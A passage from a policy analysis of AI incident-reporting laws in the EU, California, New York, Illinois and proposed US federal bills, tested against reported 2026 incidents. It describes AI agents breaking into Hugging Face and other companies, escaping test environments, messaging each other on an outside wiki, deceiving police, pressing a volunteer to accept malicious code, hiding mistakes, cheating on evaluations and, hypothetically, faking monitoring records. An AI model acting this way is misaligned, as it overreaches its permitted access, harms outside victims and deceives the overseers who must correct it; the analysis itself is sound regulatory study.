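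The wiki is an easier case. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), an article from a company that trains businesses in AI compliance, argues that the incident fell below the Act's threshold. That seems right, because nobody was hurt, an almost unused wiki is not critical infrastructure, and thousands of unwanted posts are a nuisance rather than serious harm to property. Yet the posts showed that OpenAI's agents had found a place outside the company to write to each other, and an authority would surely have wanted to know that in the weeks before researchers found the posts. The Act defines a serious incident by the damage it does, so it misses an event that matters because of what it reveals about the models.

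The state laws don't cover the other incidents of 2026 either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the break-ins disclosed by Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger California's law. Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, so only the deception trigger could apply, and it requires the model to deceive its developer. Claude deceived the police when it sent a false murder tip to them in Philadelphia, and an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute also targeted an outsider when it pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code.

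The closest match may be one of the cases OpenAI published in September, in which a model in training wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes. That at least looks like deceiving the developer, but it would be hard to show that hiding mistakes materially increased the risk of more than 50 deaths.

### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect and about two weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests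 on 29 August. 虎嗅网 reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published a full list.

In October Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that the security questions are about whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin. It asked how each company contains and tests its models in general, which suggests that the documents didn't adequately cover this. A company's account of a break-in mainly describes a single event. A formal request also has more force than an invitation, because the Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading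 answers.

Accounts differ on whether this amounts to an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fischer and Presta also describe an investigation. Virkkunen, speaking in Dublin on the day Euronews published, named no company and said only that the office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information.

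"Inquiry" is a safer word than "investigation" for now, because there is no public confirmation of formal proceedings that could find either company in breach of the Act. The office is clearly looking into what happened, so "investigating" is fair in the everyday sense. But a request for information is an early step that requires no suspicion of a breach, and the office sent the August requests to dozens of providers.

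The requests don't settle the argument about the research exemption either. The office's questions about test environments suggest that it considers testing at least partly within its remit. But it might also need the answers to work out whether the Act applies, such as which models the agents ran on and whether those models were on the European market.

### The federal bills

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in the summer of 2026 would cover far more than the state laws. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

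Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, as submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would require a detailed report within seven days, or sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The report would go to the Secretary of Commerce and include the date of discovery, any known or suspected cause, and the implications for national security or public safety. The developer could limit the report to what it knew at the time but would have to supplement it later.

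The bill would mainly require developers to report signs that a model was attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access. They would also have to report the theft of model weights and the discovery of dangerous capabilities, such as large-scale hacking or help with weapons. All of these would have to be reported even if no one had been injured.

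An exception for tests applies only if the behaviour came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in commercial use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in use. The exception would very probably not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an escape from it.

None of the three state laws has anything like the bill's near-miss clause, which covers serious dangers averted only by luck or someone else's conduct. During the UK government's tests, for example, an agent pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code, and the volunteer's refusal stopped it. However, one software project may not have been important enough for this to be a serious risk to public safety.

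The near-miss clause may add less than it seems to, because the main trigger already covers attempts. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents tried and failed to reach the internet. If the company's own controls stopped it, the near-miss clause would not have applied, but the attempt would still have been reportable under the main trigger because the agent was trying to obtain access it wasn't supposed to have.

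A trigger this broad could produce an enormous number of reports. Arnold and Llerena mention that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and some of that cheating would count as deceiving evaluators. The bill requires the Secretary to minimise undue burden when writing the detailed rules, and the number of reports would depend heavily on those rules.

The other bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It takes its definition of a critical safety incident from the state laws, but unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control would count even if they caused no death or injury. The deception trigger is unchanged. A developer would have to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts that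 support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have counted as a loss of control. Smaller incidents are harder to classify because the bill doesn't define the term. The missing definition matters less in California, where a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt. The bill has no injury requirement, so whether an incident must be reported depends on what "loss of control" means. A developer could reasonably be unsure, for example, whether it had lost control of a model that filed 20 visa applications on the wrong website.

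The next table shows when a first report would have been due under each rule, counting either from 5 July, when OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, or from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. It assumes each rule was in force at the time.

| Rule | Period | Due if counted from 5 July | Due if counted from 20 July | Would the events have qualified? |
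| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days | 20 July | 4 August | Doubtful for both |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July | Doubtful for both |
| EU code, for a cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 10 July | 25 July | Arguable for the takeover, very probable for the break-in, if the Act covers the models |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | 12 July | 27 July | Yes, if the Secretary had designated the models |
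| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July | Probable for the takeover, almost certain for the break-in |

OpenAI went public on 21 July, before every date in the column that counts from 20 July. A deadline for reporting the break-in would therefore have given no earlier warning, though it might have produced a fuller official account. In the column that counts from 5 July, the EU code's five-day deadline, like the 72-hour one considered earlier, would have meant that officials received a report before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Moran's ordinary seven-day deadline would have expired on the attack's second day. His bill's faster track might have applied if OpenAI had recognised that the risk was continuing, but the company thought it had dealt with the problem and resumed testing on 7 July.

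Moran's bill also contains a version of the safe harbour. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. A victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently of the report. California offers much less protection, mainly an exemption from public-records requests.

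### Could federal law displace the state laws?

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have frozen enforcement of those laws for ten years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so an override needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

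Moran's bill has no clause that overrides the state reporting duties, so a developer would have to report a sufficiently serious incident to both the Secretary of Commerce and Cal OES. But the bill's limits on how governments may use the federal report would also bind states. California's Attorney General couldn't cite that report as proof that the developer should have reported the same incident to Cal OES, and would have to prove the facts with other evidence.

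Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and could sue developers that failed to file them. This could be an improvement for California, since its Attorney General would see reports of incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover.

Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it complies with California's reporting rules as long as it follows that standard. The FRONTIER Act would be an obvious candidate because it has a shorter deadline and wider triggers.

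Cal OES can designate guidance documents, so Congress may not need to act. The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are voluntary, but federal agencies could issue a stricter version with definite triggers and deadlines. If Cal OES designated that version and a developer chose to follow it, any failure to meet its standards would violate California law.

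## Developers outside the commitments and the laws

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers to have signed all four of the main joint commitments on advanced AI: the EU code of practice, the White House accord, the Paris Call and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Only the EU code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, so its column in the table matters most here.

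| Developer | EU code | White House accord | Paris Call | Seoul commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | One chapter of three | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | Yes | No | Yes |
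| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | No | No | Yes |
| MiniMax | No | No | No | Yes, from 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No |

xAI's partial signature makes little difference to incident reporting. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the company signed the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines, and left out transparency and copyright. Meta refused all three chapters. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

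The list of Paris Call signatories is still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, left the text open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the company Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) notes that the US didn't sign, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the talks.

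Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories listed in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, according to MLex (2025). By then, DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed a separate set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance.

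Signing a commitment has been a poor predictor of disclosure. Meta, which had signed neither the EU code nor the Paris Call, was among the companies that Mascellino credits with disclosing a testing incident. Google had signed the EU code but said nothing about its own incident until a newspaper contacted it.

### Which developers the laws reach

A developer that has signed no voluntary commitment can still be legally required to report incidents. The US state laws and the EU's AI Act both start from the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which legislators treat as a rough measure of its power. For most language models, a common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (weights) in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

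Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. DeepSeek's V3 model, released five months later, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 crossed neither threshold, although DeepSeek reported that it beat the Llama model on most tests.

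California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that earns little can still qualify because of its parent company's revenue.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) and the California State Assembly's analysis both describe incident reporting as a duty of every frontier developer. Developers below the revenue threshold must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and provide summaries of internal risks.

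According to METR's summary of the law, however, the fine for failing to report an incident applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold. A smaller frontier developer must therefore report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. California's Attorney General might try to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices, but that use is untested.

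The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or whose impact is comparable. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can exempt a model above that threshold or designate one below it, for example because of what the model can do or how many businesses use it.

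| Rule | Who must report incidents | Who must also write a safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Developers above 10^26 operations | Those that also have revenue above $500 million |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably the same as California | The same as California (in Illinois, from 2028) |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | The same providers, if they have signed the code |
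| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (a bill) | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | Nobody |

The entry for New York and Illinois is an inference from METR's guide, which describes both laws as having the same scope as California's but doesn't distinguish between the two tiers of developers for incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would close the gap in California's law because its penalty for not reporting applies to every frontier developer.

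### A small firm with a downloaded model

Suppose a firm of 12 people in Fresno downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy and run. The original developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train it. The firm uses another 10^21 operations to turn it into a purchasing agent. The agent later gets into a supplier's server and copies the supplier's price lists.

The firm owes California no report under SB 53, because the model is below the threshold. It would still owe none if the original training had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, since the law treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, more computation than the threshold. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. Here a third would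 be 10^25 operations, and the firm used a ten-thousandth of that.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, can cover companies that fine-tune a model, but only if the Secretary finds that their changes pushed the model over a threshold. Many firms build agents without changing a model's weights.

Data-breach laws wouldn't help the supplier much either, because price lists aren't personal data. The firm may not have to tell anyone unless a contract with the supplier requires it. The firm's logs would show the intrusion if somebody read them. The supplier might notice that someone had accessed its server without knowing whose agent it was. The model's original developer would see nothing, because the copy runs on machines the developer doesn't control. If the firm had used a closed model over the internet instead, that model's developer would at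 least have a record of the agent's requests.

### A rich laboratory with almost no revenue

A hypothetical laboratory in San Francisco has raised $4 billion, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sold almost nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a real company co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, similarly raised about $2 billion in 2025 without a product. During training, the hypothetical laboratory's model gives its engineers false monitoring records, and they conclude that this demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

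That meets California's deception trigger, so the laboratory must report to Cal OES within 15 days despite its low revenue. But the state would have no safety framework or earlier risk summary to compare with the report. If the laboratory did not report, SB 53's fine would not apply to it. It could also argue that it had no obligations to the EU's AI Office because it had never released a model in Europe.

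Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would be a large developer only if it met both a spending threshold and a revenue threshold. A laboratory that had spent $4 billion but earned $10 million would therefore be exempt from the bill's framework and audit requirements. It would still have to report the incident within 72 hours, but until it did, probably only its staff would know about it.

### A foreign laboratory with worldwide downloads

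In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in Chengdu trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and posts the weights for anyone to use. Months later, a customer of a Brazilian server company runs a copy that breaks into a German hospital's computer systems and shuts down its emergency department for a day. Several patients are seriously harmed.

California's law doesn't cover the model because it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act does, because it applies to providers anywhere in the world that place such models on the European market, even free of charge, and its open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. The laboratory would have to report to the AI Office once it knew that its model was involved, but it might never find out because it has no logs from the copy.

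The AI Office would also struggle to enforce the duty. The Commission could order the laboratory to withdraw the model from the European market, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. It might also be unable to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

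The laboratory would have some duties at home. The Future of Life Institute found that Chinese rules require providers to report unlawful AI-generated content and users' misuse of their services to the authorities. These rules mainly concern content, so they are poorly suited to a break-in by a downloaded copy of a model. Chinese companies may still be better prepared than their absence from the commitments suggests. Zhipu told the institute that it had a named incident commander, had run a live emergency drill within the past year, and had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

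The public would almost certainly hear about this incident, because a hospital can't hide a closed emergency department. But it might look like an ordinary cyberattack, and the customer in Brazil might be the only person who knew that an AI agent had carried it out.

### Whether to exempt small developers

The usual arguments for exempting small developers are that compliance takes a larger share of their money, that their models are less dangerous, and that fixed costs keep new rivals out of the market.

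Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what AI incident reporting would cost on its own. The closest official figure comes from cybersecurity. In 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed that critical infrastructure operators report serious attacks. It estimated that this would cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $400 a year for each of some 316,000 organisations. The largest part of that cost was for becoming familiar with the rule, not filing reports. Similarly, if a reporting law covered every firm that builds AI agents, most of the money would probably go on finding out whether the law applied.

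The cost of reporting incidents is a poor reason to exempt a frontier developer with low revenue. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A company that can pay this can also afford to fill in California's incident form. Cost is a stronger reason to exempt it from annual audits, continuous monitoring and long safety frameworks.

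The claim that small developers have less dangerous models was more convincing when only the largest companies had access to capable ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap is still a matter of months, so a firm like the one in Fresno can run a model roughly as capable as those a large laboratory was testing a year earlier. The firm can also remove the model's safeguards. The Paris Call's signatories acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but also want to preserve the benefits of open weights for research and safety.

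Thresholds based on computation also weaken with time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which amounts to a tenfold fall in roughly 27 months. At that rate, a capability that took just over 10^26 operations to train in January 2026, when California's law took effect, would take less than 10^25 by about April 2028, below both thresholds. California's annual review could recommend a lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the law from covering more and more ordinary models as chips get cheaper, but the law still wouldn't cover dangerous models that take too little computation to reach the threshold.

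Small firms probably monitor their agents less closely too. There is little direct evidence of this, but even AISI and Anthropic had gaps in their monitoring, and a 12-person firm is unlikely to do better.

Incidents don't depend on revenue either. The research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers. Irregular, a testing contractor rather than a frontier developer, ran the tests in which Gemini and Claude broke into real companies. California's reporting duty covers incidents involving a developer's own models, so Google, not Irregular, would have been responsible for any report on the Gemini break-ins.

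There is therefore a good case for an exemption from frameworks and audits, but a weak one for an exemption from short incident reports. The case is weakest when an outsider has been harmed, because the supplier in the Fresno example needs the same warning whether the agent belongs to a company of 12 people or 5,000.

### Ways to close the gaps

Under Moran's bill, the Secretary would set thresholds that gave particular weight to whether a model could do the things developers must report, such as evading oversight or gaining unauthorised access. Capability tracks danger more closely than the number of training operations does, and a threshold based on it could cover an efficient model that took little computation to train. But somebody has to test the model first. A small firm may not know how, and any firm might prefer not to know what its model can do. Capability thresholds seem better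 suited to deciding which developers must monitor their models and file detailed reports than to deciding whether a firm must warn a victim.

A law meant to warn victims could base the duty to notify them only on what happened. Under American data-breach laws, for example, a dentist's office that loses patients' records generally has to tell the patients, however small the office is. A similar rule could require anyone whose agent enters another organisation's system without permission to notify the owner. The Fresno firm would then have to tell its supplier. The rule would not cover the false monitoring records in San Francisco, because no outsider was affected, so a legislature would still need a separate duty for frontier developers to report internal incidents.

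A short common form would reduce the cost of either kind of rule. California's form is already short, and one version could also serve New York and Illinois because all three states define an incident the same way. The form should also have a field for the model the agent was built on. If five small firms reported similar failures with the same downloaded model, an official could see a pattern that neither the individual firms nor the model's developer could see.

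The companies that run agents, often called deployers, are best placed to fill it in because they have the logs. Under the EU code, signatories should tell deployers and users how to report incidents, according to METR. But Meta and the main Chinese laboratories, which have released many of the most widely used open-weight models, haven't signed it.

Hosts can help in a more limited way. A cloud company can see that a customer's server is attacking someone, and the law could require it to preserve records and pass on a warning once a victim complains. Requiring it to inspect everything its customers' agents do would be expensive and intrusive. A site that distributes model weights, such as Hugging Face, can post a warning where people download a model, but it can't see what they do with their copies.

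Small developers could also share a reporting service. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws and worked with the companies responsible for fixing them. A similar centre for AI could take a report from the Fresno firm, trace the original developer and warn other users without naming the firm. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers only its members. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies. The Paris Call's signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

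A shared service might also suit foreign laboratories, because they could warn others without submitting to another country's regulator. But it would depend on trust between governments, and a laboratory may be reluctant to describe a dangerous failure to a body that its government believes belongs to a rival.

### Whether non-signatories gain by staying out

In Europe, a developer that doesn't sign the code has more flexibility but less certainty. Suppose that a signatory and a non-signatory each take 12 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach caused by their agents. The signatory has clearly missed the code's five-day deadline. The non-signatory can argue that 12 days was not "undue delay", but the AI Office might still judge it by the code's deadline. Proving compliance without the code could also take more work, since the European Commission expects signing to reduce a provider's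 administrative burden.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. There is little sign of lighter scrutiny so far, and the promise of smaller fines is untested. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents. But the two companies drew attention by disclosing those incidents, and a company outside the code would probably have faced at least as many questions after the same disclosures.

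Developers gain much less by avoiding the White House accord or the Paris Call, which set no reporting deadlines. A company that refuses to join may lose some goodwill with the government concerned, but Google hasn't visibly suffered for staying out of the Paris Call.

Developers that no statute covers have the larger advantage. A long silence from OpenAI or Anthropic might make people suspicious because outsiders have come to expect announcements from them, but nobody expects to hear from the many firms that run downloaded models. A few developers could choose to stay outside the statutes. A company would have little reason to turn away $500 million of revenue to avoid writing a safety framework, but one planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop slightly early, stay under California's threshold and owe the state no incident reports. Any later fine-tuning would also have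 to keep the model under the threshold, since PolicyRisk notes that fine-tuning counts toward the total.

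## What concealing a known incident can cost

Under US law, the penalty for concealing an incident depends on how the developer does it. The developer can stay silent when nothing requires a report, fail to file a report that the law requires, file a false or incomplete one, or destroy the evidence. For the same incident, the result may be no penalty, a fine, or prison for its staff.

### Silence, missed reports, false reports and destroyed evidence

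A developer that has no legal duty to report an incident and hasn't promised to can usually stay silent. KQED concluded in July 2026 that California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. The main exceptions protect people who do business with the company. California courts can treat silence as fraud when only one party to a deal knows an important fact, or when one party has told the other only part of the truth. A hospital renewing its subscription might rely on that rule, but a small shop whose server an AI agent entered could not, because it has no dealings with the developer.

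Failing to make a required report is a civil violation under the state AI laws. Under SB 53, the company is in breach whether an executive hid the incident or a lawyer honestly misread the definition of a reportable incident. Intent presumably affects the size of the fine, which depends on how severe the violation was.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and bans large developers from making misleading claims about following their own frameworks. A false incident report would often break that rule, but an incomplete one is harder to punish. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, so a report that was honest when filed can stay in the state's files after the developer knows it is wrong.

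Lying to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers making false statements and deliberately hiding a fact that the speaker had a duty to disclose. A developer probably breaks no federal law by telling CISA nothing about an incident, but it commits a felony if it volunteers an account it knows to be false. An honest mistake isn't a crime, so the risk to a candid company is small, but a cautious lawyer could still conclude that it is safer not to report.

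Destroying evidence carries the heaviest penalty. Since 2002, anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction has faced up to 20 years in prison, even if the agency hasn't opened an investigation. For an AI developer, the records would be agents' transcripts and server logs. Deleting them on a routine schedule is lawful unless someone does it to obstruct an inquiry or the company already expects a lawsuit. In a federal civil case, a judge can tell the jury to assume that electronic records destroyed on purpose would have hurt the company's case. SB 53 requires developers that publish redacted documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but it has no such rule for logs.

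| Conduct | Main US law | What the authorities must show | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence with no duty and no promise | None | — | None |
| Missed report | SB 53, and from 2027 the New York and Illinois laws | The event met the definition and the developer didn't report it in time | $1 million per violation in California |
| False or incomplete report | SB 53, or the federal false-statements law if a federal agency received it | The statement was materially false, and under federal law that the speaker knew it | $1 million per violation, or five years in prison |
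| Destroyed evidence | Federal obstruction law | Intent to obstruct | 20 years in prison |

### Fines under the AI laws

| Law | Maximum fine for not reporting | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, in court |
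| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to California's, according to METR | The state |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through the AI Office |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut both by 90% in an amendment, bringing them closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) also rules out private lawsuits under the Act, so a victim would depend on the Attorney General to bring a case.

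To operate a frontier model in Illinois, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The state's emergency management agency can fine the developer $1,000 a day if it has no such statement or has put false information in it. Unlike the other state fines, this one keeps growing while the false statement stands, though a full year of it comes to $365,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

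The European fine can be much larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion of annual revenue, Europe's maximum is $600 million and California's is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The European maximum also applies to a provider that answers the AI Office's requests for information incorrectly or incompletely.

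None of these fines falls on individuals, but an older California criminal law does apply to managers. A manager who knows of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice must tell the state's workplace safety agency and warn the affected employees within 15 days, or face up to three years in prison. The law covers only dangers that could kill or badly injure someone, so it wouldn't apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

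### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face itself had not sued by early October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces and commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defence, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported, but neither request was a legal claim.

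Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, brought the first lawsuit on 29 September. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and that this was also an unlawful business practice. It wants an injunction but no damages. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, notes that a California law passed in 2025 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". On 12 November four other nonprofits sued five developers, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in.

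Those two suits are mainly about the incidents themselves, but California's own suit is also about what OpenAI said. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading customers and the public about how safely it tested its models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

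According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure not previously known outside the company. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, or about a third. This doesn't prove concealment, because many of the rest may have been minor, and perhaps no law required OpenAI to publish any of them. OpenAI also told some of the victims. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that it has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Still, the figures suggest that a count based on published incidents could be too low by a factor of about three, even at a developer that was publishing more than most.

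Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A company may object to a subpoena, and the state can then ask a judge to enforce it, so an incomplete answer isn't a crime in the way a false one can be. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

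The total penalties are hard to predict. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. It has not asked for SB 53's $1 million fine, which fits the state's earlier view that the break-in fell below that law's reporting threshold. More cases may follow, since a coalition of 15 states has made its own demands of OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

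### What partners can do

Many business contracts contain a notice clause, which states what a supplier has to tell its customer, how quickly, and from what moment the period runs. For personal data, the law adds duties that the parties can't bargain away:

- Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company that handles personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator. The maximum fine for failing in either duty is 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher.
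- Under US health privacy law, a developer that handles patients' records for a hospital must tell the hospital of a breach within 60 days at the latest.
- Under California law, a company that holds certain personal data for someone else must notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach.

These rules are designed for a breach at a company that holds data for its customer, and they fit badly when a developer's agents take data from an organization the developer has no dealings with. Any duty to tell the people affected then falls on the victim, which may not know about the intrusion. Bonta alleges in his complaint that some of OpenAI's agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Those are plainly personal data under European law, but most US breach laws apply only if the records also include something like a social security or bank account number. Even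 a victim that knew of the intrusion might therefore not have to tell its employees.

In a contract claim, deliberate concealment matters mainly because it can remove the limit on damages. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $2 million a year under a contract that caps damages at one year's fees. The developer doesn't tell the hospital about an incident, and a prompt warning would have prevented a $5 million loss. The hospital can recover at most $2 million if the developer merely missed the notice period, but if the hospital can prove fraud, it can probably claim all $5 million and perhaps punitive damages. California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though it can still limit them for an ordinary breach.

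The hospital could also end its contract. Courts generally allow this after a serious breach, and a supplier that hid an incident will find it hard to argue that the breach was minor. An insurer may refuse to pay for losses that the developer reported too late. The greatest threat would come from a cloud host, since a frontier developer can't train or run its models without one. Hosts' terms of use typically forbid breaking into other people's systems. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A host that cut off a developer it had invested in would damage its own investment, so it would more likely privately demand better monitoring.

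### What investors must hear

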